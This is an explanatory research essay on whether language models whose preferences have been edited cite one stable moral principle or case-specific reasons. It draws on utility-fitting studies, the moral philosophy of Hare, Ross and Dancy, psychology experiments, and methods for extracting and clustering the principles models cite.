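# Whether language models cite one stable principle or item-specific reasons after a preference edit

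## What does it mean to edit a model's preferences and then ask for its reasons?

A preference edit is a deliberate change to what a language model chooses or favours. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices, whether or not the model has feelings. Developers edit preferences by training the model further or by altering its internal state while it runs. Anyone can then ask the edited model why it picked one option over another and compare its answers across many cases. It might cite the same general rule each time or give different reasons for different cases. The difference matters to a developer who wants the edit to carry over to new situations, because a list of remembered cases doesn't show how to decide a new one.

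Suppose a clinic can give one course of physiotherapy to either Ruth or Omar. Ruth is in constant pain, and the treatment would help her slightly. Omar's pain comes and goes, and the treatment would help him much more. A developer retrains a model to favour the worse-off person in allocation dilemmas, and it then picks Ruth. When a user asks why, the model might write that the worse-off person should come first. It might equally write that Ruth has waited longer, or that constant pain wears a person down.

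### How repeated choices become a preference

A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of its preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore used repeated forced choices. They described two states of the world as options A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only the letter. They drew 20 answers per pair, ten with the options in each order, and used the share of answers for each state as the strength of the preference. If 17 of 20 answers favour treating Ruth, the model prefers that state with probability 0.85.

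Swapping the order of the options is important because the order can determine the answer. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format allows no neutral answer. Averaging over the two orders turns it into an even split. To support their interpretation, they report that, across many models, utilities predict unseen choices better after this averaging.

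A utility function condenses all these comparisons into one number per outcome. Suppose that an agent has a preference, or is indifferent, between any two outcomes on a list, and that its preferences never run in a circle. Then some function U exists with U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Real choices are noisy, so researchers usually fit a probabilistic version, the Thurstonian model, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. Each outcome gets a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ², independent of the others. To predict a choice between x and y, one divides the gap between their means by the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities:

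$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing x is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the mean of x is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 1, z is about 0.71, so the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The utilities can be fitted from a subset of the possible comparisons. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose ranking was still uncertain. They then tested the fitted utilities on held-out pairs. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a coin-flipping baseline. Later papers use the same method with small variations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits 12,500 comparisons over 500 items and gives every item the same variance, while *When Preferences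 Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option.

Utilities do not capture a model's reasons. A model that picks Ruth because she is worse off could have the same utilities as one that picks her because her name comes earlier in some list it has absorbed. Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" only in the technical sense of a number that reproduces a ranking, whatever values produced it. The term does not imply utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks acts by total well-being. They concede that some moral rules fit this format badly, because a flat prohibition would need infinite values.

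### Four ways to change the choice

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects dilemmas and the answers the model should give, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. Training lowers −log P(y|x), where x is the dilemma and y is the desired answer. If y is only the letter that stands for Ruth, the training data contains no reasons, but if y is a paragraph ending in a choice, the model learns to imitate the paragraph too.

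Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works on pairs of answers. For each dilemma the developer supplies a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before the edit, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the edited model stays to the original. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the old model, than the worse answer does. Training can lower the loss through any difference between the two answers. If the answers favouring Ruth also dwell on pain, the edit may teach the model to dwell on pain.

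In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring function rewards them. The score may come from a simple check that the answer names the worse-off person, or from a second model trained to predict human judgments, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training raises the average score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the score depends only on the final choice, training makes any reasoning that tends to lead to choosing Ruth more common, whether or not it is sound. It doesn't consistently push explanations written after the choice in any direction.

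Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A common approach is to run the model on texts that do and do not show a trait, such as answers that favour the worse-off person and answers that do not, and take the average difference in activations as a direction v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv, shifts the model towards the trait, and removing the addition restores the old behaviour. The added vector can stay in place while the model explains its choice, so steering may affect the explanation as directly as it affects the choice. Mazeika and colleagues name representation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering, as a direction for future work, but they used supervised fine-tuning for their own edit.

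### The simulated citizen assembly

A citizen assembly is a group of people, selected by lot to be representative, who deliberate on a contested issue. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one because they had found political bias and unequal valuations of human lives in unedited models, and wanted to replace these with more defensible preferences. They wrote 12,746 questions, each a choice between two outcomes from a pool of 373. For every question they drew six citizen profiles from 2023 US Census data, covering age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence, and randomly assigned each citizen a Democratic or Republican affiliation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, played each citizen and cast a vote. The procedure has no step where the citizens talk to one another.

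The vote share became the training target. If p is the fraction of the six votes for the first option, the loss on that question is

$$-p\log P(o_1|q)-(1-p)\log P(o_2|q)$$

where P(o₁|q) is the probability that the model's one-token answer to question q names the first option. This loss is lowest when that probability equals p. A vote of four to two therefore trains the model to give the majority's answer about two times in three, and the edit carries over the assembly's divisions along with its verdicts. A further term penalised changes in the model's activations on ordinary instruction-following text, to protect its general abilities.

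Mazeika and colleagues applied this to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two passes over 10,196 questions. On 2,550 held-out questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which removed about two thirds of the disagreement. That is a substantial change, but the test is fairly easy. Each outcome appears in 68 questions on average, so a held-out question mostly recombines outcomes the model has already seen in other pairings.

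There is less evidence on behaviour further from the training format. Mazeika and colleagues measure utility maximisation by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and counting how often the model names the option its own utilities rank highest. This rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after the edit. They call it mostly preserved, which is reasonable, but the relative loss is almost a fifth from a low starting point. They also report less political bias, based on a plot of preferences over US policy proposals in which the edited model sits apart from the cluster of unedited ones. They describe the work as a proof of concept because language models stood in for people.

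The edit's most important feature for the question of reasons is that its targets are vote tallies, which leave out the voters' reasons. Suppose four simulated citizens vote for Ruth, two because she is worse off, one because she has waited longer and one because she has children, while two vote for Omar because he would gain more. The model receives only the number 0.67. A new set of six profiles votes on the next question, so the model also has no fixed electorate whose outlook it could learn.

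Tallies can also fail to fit any single ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank three patients by need, as Ruth, Omar, Lena. Another third rank them by expected benefit, as Omar, Lena, Ruth, and the rest by time on the waiting list, as Lena, Ruth, Omar. Two thirds then prefer Ruth to Omar, two thirds prefer Omar to Lena, and two thirds prefer Lena to Ruth. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, even though every voter follows one clear principle. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) makes the general point for the Thurstonian model that an average over several types of voter need not be Thurstonian.

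The votes in the simulated assembly could still follow a single principle, because one model cast them all and some tendency of that model may run through every profile it played. The votes were regular enough for a much smaller model to predict the majority vote on nine in ten new pairs, but we can't tell from its choices alone whether it relied on something like a principle or on many local associations. Mazeika and colleagues report no justifications from the edited model, and their prompt allows it to answer only with a letter.

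### Reasons before the choice and reasons after it

When a model can write more than the letter of its choice, it can give a reason before or after choosing. A pre-decision reason comes before the model states its choice and can therefore influence it, while a post-decision reason explains a choice the model has already stated.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before deciding whom to save; in the other they decided first and then gave their reasoning. The researchers labelled each reason as consequentialist if it appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, or deontological if it appealed to duties, rights or fairness. Their score, the share of consequentialist reasons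 minus the share of deontological ones, runs from −1 to +1. Averaged over all models, it was 0.052 for reasons given before the decision and 0.230 for reasons given after it. This gap is better supported than the researchers' summary that models tend to be deontological before the decision and consequentialist after it, because the average before the decision is close to an even split.

The choices also changed. Where the two groups differed in size, models that reasoned first scored 0.792 on a measure of how often they saved the larger group, against 0.641 for models that decided first. Asking for a reason first therefore affects the choice, so the two conditions do not provide competing explanations of the same decision. An edited model that has learned to favour Ruth through one-letter answers has not been trained to reason towards that choice, and a few sentences of reasoning might make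 it choose Omar again.

Samway and colleagues also found that a model's tendency to save the larger group correlated more closely with the mix of reasons it gave before deciding than with the mix it gave afterwards. They suggest that models may give reasons after a decision because an explanation is expected, and they acknowledge that correlations cannot establish what caused the choice. A reason given before the decision is more likely to have played a part in it, but it may also have played none.

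### The question, put through the example

Suppose the developer then gives the retrained model several hundred allocation dilemmas and collects a justification for each choice. The dilemmas vary in how much the worse-off person would gain from the resource, from the most to the least, and in whether they concern medicine, housing or schooling. The model picks the worse-off person nearly every time, so the edit has worked, judged by the model's choices.

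The justifications could still look very different. They might converge, with the model citing the priority of the worse off in case after case. They might be item-specific, such as Ruth's sleepless nights or a tenant's broken boiler, and never be offered as a general rule. Or the model might cite the greatest total benefit whenever the worse-off person gains most, and switch to need whenever that person gains least. In this last pattern, an opportunistic shift, the cited principle depends on which option the model favours, not on the morally relevant features of the case.

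Existing experiments each supply part of this test. Mazeika and colleagues edited preferences and counted choices, while Samway and colleagues collected reasons over hundreds of dilemmas from models whose preferences they had not edited. Nobody appears to have published a study that edits a preference, collects the model's reasons over a large set of dilemmas and measures whether they converge. Even with such data, the answer would depend on how finely one divides principles. Samway and colleagues' list of reasons has separate entries for "Egalitarianism", "Save the Vulnerable" and "Save the Underprivileged", and a model could cite any of them to defend treating Ruth.

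## What counts as one stable principle, and must a coherent agent have one?

A model's justifications rest on one stable principle if the model cites the same general rule across many dilemmas (recurrence), the rule supports the option the model chose in each (support), and the rule is specific enough to rule some options out (exclusion).

The recurrence condition covers only dilemmas to which the rule applies. A rule about keeping promises can be stable even if the model never mentions it where nobody has promised anything. The support condition fails when a model picks Omar, who is not the worse-off person, for the physiotherapy and explains that the worse-off person should come first.

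A vague rule fails as a principle because it doesn't exclude any choice. Suppose the retrained model explains nearly every choice with "do what is fair". The phrase never conflicts with a choice because it fits all of them. Treating Ruth is fair because she is worse off, treating Omar is fair because his relief matters as much as hers and he would get more of it, and tossing a coin is fair because it gives both an equal chance. Someone who knew only the rule and the dilemma could not predict what the model would pick. With the rule "the worse-off person comes first", they could predict Ruth, and choosing Omar would break the rule. The model could make "fair" more specific by saying what makes an allocation fair, but it would then be citing a different rule.

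Whether a rule excludes any choice also depends on the set of dilemmas. "Help people in pain" would rule out giving the treatment to a healthy person, but it doesn't determine whether Ruth or Omar should get it. If the worse-off person gained the most in every dilemma, a rule of need and a rule of greatest benefit would lead to the same choices.

Psychologists use "principle" in two senses. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, apply it to any single factor that consistently changes people's moral judgments, whether or not they can name it. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, reserve it for explicit standards that people would endorse on reflection. The three conditions concern explicit rules, so a model could meet all of them even if its choices depend on something else. For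 example, it might cite need every time but pick Ruth because it has learned to react to words like "constant" and "severe".

### Five patterns behind the same choices

The retrained model might face three dilemmas and pick the worse-off person in each. In the clinic, it picks Ruth, who would gain less than Omar. In a housing office, it gives a flat to Ines, who sleeps in her car and would gain more from it than Paul, whose current flat is damp. In a school, it gives a tutoring place to Tom, who is further behind than Aisha but would make less progress. The school had also promised Tom the place. The model could justify these same three choices in very different ways.

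| Pattern | Clinic: Ruth | Housing: Ines | Tutoring: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principle | "Ruth is worse off, and the worse-off person comes first." | "Ines is worse off, so she comes first." | "Tom is worse off, so he comes first." |
| Several principles with a stated order | "Promises come first, then need. There is no promise here, and Ruth's need is greater." | "There is no promise here, and Ines's need is greater." | "The school promised Tom the place, and promises come first." |
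| Item-specific reasons | "Ruth has not slept through a night since March." | "Ines's car has no heating." | "Tom has an exam in June." |
| Opportunistic shifts | "Need matters more than how much good the treatment does." | "The flat should go where it does the most good." | "Need matters more than how much progress a pupil makes." |
| Fixed phrase | "I chose the option that respects everyone's dignity." | "I chose the option that respects everyone's dignity." | "I chose the option that respects everyone's dignity." |

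A reader can use a stated order of priorities to predict what a model will choose. If the school had promised the place to Aisha, a model that puts promises before need should pick her. The model has to state the order, or apply it predictably in new cases, because a reader can always invent an order that fits three past choices. The same applies to a condition such as "need comes first unless the other person would gain ten times as much".

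Each opportunistic justification looks fine by itself because it cites a specific rule that supports the choice. The problem appears only when someone applies the housing rule to the clinic, where the treatment would do the most good for Omar. A defender could answer that both need and benefit affect the model's choices, and that it mentioned whichever stood out. Both considerations support the same choice for Ines, so her case can't show whether this is true. It would help to know whether benefit ever leads the model to give up an option it otherwise favours.

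A fixed phrase can be precise and still be unconnected to the model's choices. For example, a model might write that the worse-off person should get priority even when it has just picked the better-off one. Researchers can detect this only in dilemmas where the model picks the better-off person, which are rare after a successful edit.

Item-specific reasons are the hardest of the five to judge, because they could come from a model with no rule or from one that attends closely to each case. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether good moral judgment needs general rules, and their arguments bear on how to interpret such reasons.

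### Four views on whether reasons must be general

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgments are universalizable. Someone who says Ruth ought to get the treatment must say the same of anyone else whose situation is relevantly similar, so the reason can't be that she is Ruth. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "ought".

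Universalizability allows very specific principles, because Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. "Treat whoever is in constant pain, unless another patient would gain five times as much and has small children" is universal because it names no individual, but it is very specific. An agent could hold hundreds of such principles. Hare rules out citing Ruth's sleepless nights and then ignoring the next patient's, unless some other difference between the cases explains why.

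No two real cases are exactly alike, so an agent can always find a difference. Hare answered this objection by requiring the judgment to hold in hypothetical cases as well, including one where the speaker is in the other person's position. A creditor who wants his debtor imprisoned must accept that he should go to prison if he were the debtor. This doesn't block every convenient exception, since a fanatic might accept the result. With a model, though, a researcher can easily write the hypothetical case and check its response.

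W. D. Ross thought that no single principle could account for ordinary moral judgment. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it always counts but a weightier duty can override it. In one of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. If total good were all that mattered, breaking the promise would be right. Ross thought that breaking it plainly wasn't right, and concluded that the promise has weight of its own.

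Ross did not fully rank these duties, although he thought the duty not to harm is usually stricter than the duty to help. His critics object that without a ranking, an agent can defend almost any choice by naming whichever duty supports it. That makes a follower of Ross look much like an opportunist, but in Ross's theory a duty still counts when another outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise for good reason, for example, may still owe the other person something. A model that reasoned this way would pick Ruth and acknowledge that Omar's larger gain counted against the choice.

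Jonathan Dancy rejected even Ross's assumption that a given feature always counts in the same direction. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defended holism about reasons, the view that a feature can favour an act in one case and be irrelevant or count against it in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if he had stolen it from a library. Ruth's constant pain would usually favour treating her, but it might count against doing so if it showed that her nerves no longer respond to physiotherapy. Dancy's particularism holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, and that a good judge looks at how the features of each case combine.

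Particularism still constrains what an agent may say. Dancy accepts that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If pain counts for treatment in one case but against it in another, another difference between the cases must explain the reversal.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism does not support particularism, because a principle can include its own exceptions. "Return a borrowed book to the lender unless he stole it" is still a principle, even though the reason it describes depends on context. A particularist will say that the list of exceptions never ends, so McKeever and Ridge allow default principles, on which a feature counts as a reason unless something else in the situation explains why it doesn't. They also argue that people who reliably judge new cases correctly must have a finite grasp of what matters,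 which those people could in theory spell out. They conclude that moral thinkers should look for principles even if nobody has a complete set yet.

Their reply shows that changing reasons can be compatible with principles, but it is less useful for assessing a model. "Need counts unless something explains why it doesn't" rules out very little until someone specifies the exceptions. A model could cite such a principle in every dilemma and still be as hard to predict as one that cites fairness.

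None of these views requires a coherent agent to have one principle. Hare would accept one principle, an ordered set, or item-specific reasons that the agent applies to every similar case. Ross would accept several principles with no stated order, if each has weight wherever it applies. Dancy would accept item-specific reasons, even ones that reverse, if another feature of the case explains the reversal. McKeever and Ridge would accept those reasons as a starting point, but would expect that someone could work out the conditions they depend on. All five philosophers would object if the reasons changed but nothing relevant in the case did. A developer may still prefer a model with one principle because it is easier to predict.

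### How people use principles they take to be general

People often fall short of that shared standard. Uhlmann and colleagues first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. Most said that race (87%) and nationality (87%) should not matter, but 62% said that age should.

They then gave 88 students a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read that he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Students rated both the act and general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save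 more people. Liberal students endorsed the sacrifice for the greater good more strongly when Chip was the victim, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference.

Since the race of the people saved also changed, Uhlmann and colleagues ran a second study with 176 participants. In this one, an injured man was thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat, and only his name varied. Liberals again endorsed the sacrifice more when he was named Chip. The researchers asked the non-student participants whether their answers would have changed if the victim had been of a different race, and 92% said no.

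Uhlmann and colleagues tested whether the liberal participants shifted because they sincerely thought that race mattered, for instance because of past injustice, which would have made the shift legitimate. They gave 38 students both footbridge versions in turn. Students who believed that race was relevant should have answered the two versions differently, but the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98, and 24 students gave exactly the same ratings both times. All 38 wrote that race should play no part.

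Liberals who read about Tyrone first were also less willing to accept either sacrifice than liberals who read about Chip first, but the evidence for this is weaker. The statistical test has 68 degrees of freedom, too many for a comparison between 38 people. The analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as independent evidence.

In another study, conservatives were the ones who shifted. Among 144 students, the more conservative were more willing to accept civilian deaths when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. This comparison is less clean because the attackers and their cause changed along with the victims, so a student could consistently hold that one side's cause justified more civilian deaths than the other's.

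To create the motive directly, a final experiment had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic or multicultural words before reading one of the military scenarios. When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotic group scored 4.17 on endorsement of the greater good, compared with 3.59 for the multicultural group. When the victims were American, the groups did not differ reliably. The interaction between the words and the scenario was only borderline significant, at p = 0.05.

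The main limitation of Uhlmann and colleagues' evidence on cited principles is their measure. Their scores combine verdicts on the case and agreement with general statements, so it is unclear how much support for the principles themselves changed. Participants also rated statements supplied by the researchers and did not write their own justifications.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether professional philosophers hold firmer principles than other people. They used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why it might be acceptable to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one (Switch), but not to push a man into its path to save the five (Push). In Push, the man's death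 is the means of saving the others.

The order of the two cases affected how philosophers judged them. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), 54% rated the two acts equally when Switch (diverting the boxcar) came first, and 73% did when Push (pushing the man) came first. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the diversion too, but approving of the diversion rarely leads them to approve of the push.

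The researchers then asked the philosophers whether they accepted the doctrine itself. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% did after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first. The gap widened to 70% in one arrangement and 28% in the other when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, also encouraged either different or equal ratings. Among those with philosophy PhDs who worked in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not depend on the order, possibly because they didn't connect it with the cases.

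Jeremy Pierce, a reader of that post, objected as a particularist that the proper way to do ethics is to work back from judgments about cases to a principle. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found afterwards may well be true and well defended. He thought the problem was that the endorsements depended on something the philosophers would not accept as a reason. This seems right, and it applies to models too, so a reason a model gives after its choice is not suspect merely because it came later.

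The effect on principles did not reappear in the larger follow-up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Order again changed judgments about cases, by roughly as much for philosophers as for the others. But 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, compared with 62% when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from before. The design had also changed, for example by dropping the moral luck cases and asking half the participants to reflect before answering. The condition most like the original included only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research, too few to confirm or reject the old result. There is strong evidence that order changes philosophers'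 verdicts, but it is still unclear whether it changes their principles.

The follow-up did find another sign of opportunism, among non-philosophers. Some participants saw Push, and others saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man. In both, his death is the means of saving the five, so the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to treat them differently. Yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after Push and 50% after Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that physical contact made Push seem worse than Switch, and that people then used double effect as a convenient explanation. The difference among philosophers was smaller and not statistically reliable.

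### Following a rule without being able to state it

People's judgments can also follow a consistent rule when their justifications vary. Cushman and colleagues asked 332 people to rate harmful acts in pairs of scenarios that differed in one factor. The factor was whether the harm came from an action or an omission, was a means or a side effect, or involved physical contact. In 17 of 18 pairs, ratings differed reliably in the expected direction. Participants then saw pairs of scenarios they had rated differently, side by side, and explained why their ratings differed.

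Coders counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the two cases that could account for the ratings. Explanations were sufficient 81% of the time for action and omission, 60% for physical contact, and 32% for means and side effects. In 22% of explanations for the means and side-effect pairs, people expressed uncertainty about how to justify their answers. Others invented facts that were not in the story or claimed to have clicked the wrong button. People could often identify physical contact as the factor but refused to defend it, and 13% of explanations for those pairs denied that the two cases differed morally.

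The high figure for action and omission doesn't prove that people reasoned from that rule. Seeing the two scenarios together makes the difference easier to spot, and Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have worked out the rule only when asked to explain. The low figure for means and side effects is more informative, because the ratings followed a pattern that most explanations failed to capture. Cushman and Greene (2011) likewise conclude that people sometimes judge in line with well-known philosophical principles without being aware of them. If the same can happen in a model, item-specific reasons would be weak evidence that its choices lack a common rule.

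### Holding the case fixed

The test for opportunism is to keep the morally relevant features fixed and change only which option the model favours. If the model then cites a different principle, the shift is opportunistic. Citing a different principle may be legitimate when the morally relevant features differ.

The test needs a change that alters the model's choice without giving it a reason to choose differently. Reordering the options can do this. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" whether the money or the car was listed first. Suppose the model picks Ruth when her name comes first, citing the principle that need matters more than total benefit, and picks Omar when his name comes first. If it now cites the principle that total benefit matters more than need, its principle has changed along with its choice. If it still cites need, its principle is stable but no longer supports its choice.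 A model that reasons like Ross might answer both times that need favours Ruth, benefit favours Omar and the case is close. Its reasons would not be opportunistic, even though its choice would be unstable.

Giving the edited model different versions of a dilemma is more useful than comparing the model before and after the preference edit. The before-and-after comparison also keeps the dilemma fixed while the favoured option changes, but if the edited model cites a new principle, the result is hard to interpret because the developer may have wanted the model to learn one.

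A strong edit makes this harder, since the model may pick Ruth regardless of the order. A researcher could start the model's answer with the choice of Omar and let the model justify it. The result would be weaker evidence, because a fluent case for Omar may show only that the model can argue for an assigned side.

Researchers should put the two versions in separate conversations. In Uhlmann and colleagues' study, liberals who saw only one version responded differently depending on the name, but students who saw both together rated them nearly the same. If a model keeps no memory between conversations, researchers can give it each version many times without the other affecting its answers, which they can't do with a person. They can then compare the two versions within a single subject and check that the shift is larger than the usual variation between samples.

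Researchers also need to establish which features are relevant before they look at the results. Age would be a poor example of an irrelevant feature, because most of the students in the pre-test thought it should count. A particularist would say that a feature can be irrelevant in general and still matter in one case. Asking about the specific dilemma is therefore safer, as Uhlmann and colleagues did when they asked students about race after the footbridge scenarios. With a model, the researcher can ask in a separate conversation, so that the answer isn't just a defense of a choice the model has just made.

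## How can the principles a model cites be extracted and grouped?

To tell whether a model has changed its principle, a researcher has to identify which principle the model cites in a given text. Models rarely state a rule in the same words twice, and they often give several reasons at once. The researcher has to elicit a justification, split it into separate reasons, restate each reason as a general rule, group the rules that mean the same thing, and check the groups by hand. Choices at each step can affect whether the same answers appear to rest on one principle or on many unrelated reasons.

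### From a paragraph to a rule

The request for a justification shouldn't suggest what to say. If the prompt asks which moral principle supports the choice, a model that would otherwise have mentioned only Ruth's sleepless nights will probably supply a principle. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) used a more neutral prompt, which didn't mention values and told the model to decide whether someone's behaviour in a dilemma was acceptable, then explain the verdict concisely. In another condition, they gave models a profile of 60 moral values, weighted by how often people cite them, and told the models to follow it. The models' ten most-cited values then made up 51.3% of all the values they cited, down from 81.6%. A list of principles in the prompt can therefore change the reasons that the researcher wants to study.

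A justification may contain several reasons. "Ruth is in constant pain, and she has waited longer" contains two, and a researcher who records only one loses information. But splitting too finely creates duplicates. In an example from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), GPT-4o read a three-sentence argument for confronting a friend who eats your food without asking. It extracted four values that a reader might well see as one principle: respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property.

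Next, each reason needs rewording so that it can apply to other cases. A prompt in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tells an LLM judge to avoid both bare labels and details specific to the situation. For Ruth, "the worse-off person should come first" would be about right, while "need" would be too bare and "treat Ruth because her pain never stops" too particular. The judge must also quote the shortest passage that supports each principle, so that a human can check it against the text, and ignore any view that the writer only mentions or fully rejects.

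This rewording can create principles that the model never cited. If the model wrote only that Ruth has not slept through a night since March, it gave an item-specific reason. A judge told to generalise may reword this as the rule "those who suffer most come first". Researchers should therefore record, before any rewording, whether the text stated a general rule. *VAL-Bench* (2025) similarly distinguishes values that a text states from values that a judge infers from its phrasing. Inferred rules aren't cited principles, but they are worth keeping in a separate column because a model might follow a rule it doesn't state.

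### Labels from a fixed list

The simplest way to group the principles a model cites is to write a list of principles in advance and have an LLM judge assign each justification to one or more of them. Samway and colleagues did this with 16 kinds of rationale for trolley-style dilemmas. A fixed list makes it easy to compare a model before and after a preference edit because the labels stay the same, but the judge can't identify principles that aren't on the list.

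The instructions to the judge matter as much as the list. In *VAL-Bench*, GPT-4.1 lists up to five values for each question, and a judge then checks whether a response supports any of them. Support anywhere in the response counts, even if the response gives another value more weight. This method can identify which values a response mentions, but it would fail for Ruth and Omar. A model that picks Ruth while conceding that Omar would gain more would be marked as supporting both need and benefit, and so would a model that picks Omar while conceding that Ruth is worse off. To tell the two responses apart, the judge has to record which consideration each one gave more weight.

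### Labels built from the text

Researchers can instead derive the list from the justifications. Russo and colleagues did this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They first had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them or side with the narrator. The dilemmas came with 51,776 human verdicts and written rationales, and the researchers collected the same number from language models.

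They then used an existing model, Value Kaleidoscope, to extract the values in every rationale. This gave 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to compare, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". A clustering program sorted these into 73 groups, but the groups were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o-mini named the groups, removed redundant ones and moved misplaced expressions. Five research assistants then merged, split and rearranged the groups, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

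The agreement between the assistants is better evidence for the list than for what was grouped under each label. According to their instructions, the task would take an estimated 30 to 45 minutes, which would mean reading more than 80 expressions a minute. The published list also has only 59 entries and leaves out honesty, which is among the ten most common values for both humans and models.

Models drew on a much narrower range of values than humans did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they cited, compared with 35.2% for the human top ten, although the two lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' citations and 5.5% of humans'. Russo and colleagues also calculated the normalised entropy of the values cited for each dilemma, a measure of spread that is 0 when every rationale cites the same value and 1 when citations are spread evenly.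 It averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for humans.

This doesn't show that models hold steadier principles than people. The human rationales come from many commenters, whose differences add to the range of values cited, so any one commenter might draw on as few values as a model does. The labels are also single values rather than rules, and a value such as "care" is as vague as the principle "do what is fair".

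### Clustering rules by meaning

A third approach lets a program group the rules before anyone names them. It grew out of work by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, on a different problem. Preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in methods such as DPO, usually contain no reasons for the choices. Constitutional AI, an earlier training method, uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to judge a model's answers. Findeis and colleagues reversed this by starting from the judgments and searching for a constitution that would reproduce them:

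$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the share of choices that match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed. The method has five steps:

1. Generation. A language model sees one pair of texts and the recorded choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as preferring the more polite text.
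2. Clustering. An embedding model converts each rule into a long list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the rules into k groups around k central points. The researcher sets k.
3. Subsampling. The program picks one rule at random from each group and drops the others as duplicates.
4. Testing. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and votes for the first text, the second text or "not relevant".
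5. Filtering. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a set of human preferences, so that a model relying on its own taste would usually be wrong. With an extracted constitution, the model matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without one. In a larger version of the test, the figures were 61% and 34%. The constitutions clearly captured something about the data, but clustering may have contributed little. Performance fell on every dataset when the researchers removed testing and filtering, whereas removing the deduplication steps helped on two datasets and hurt on two.

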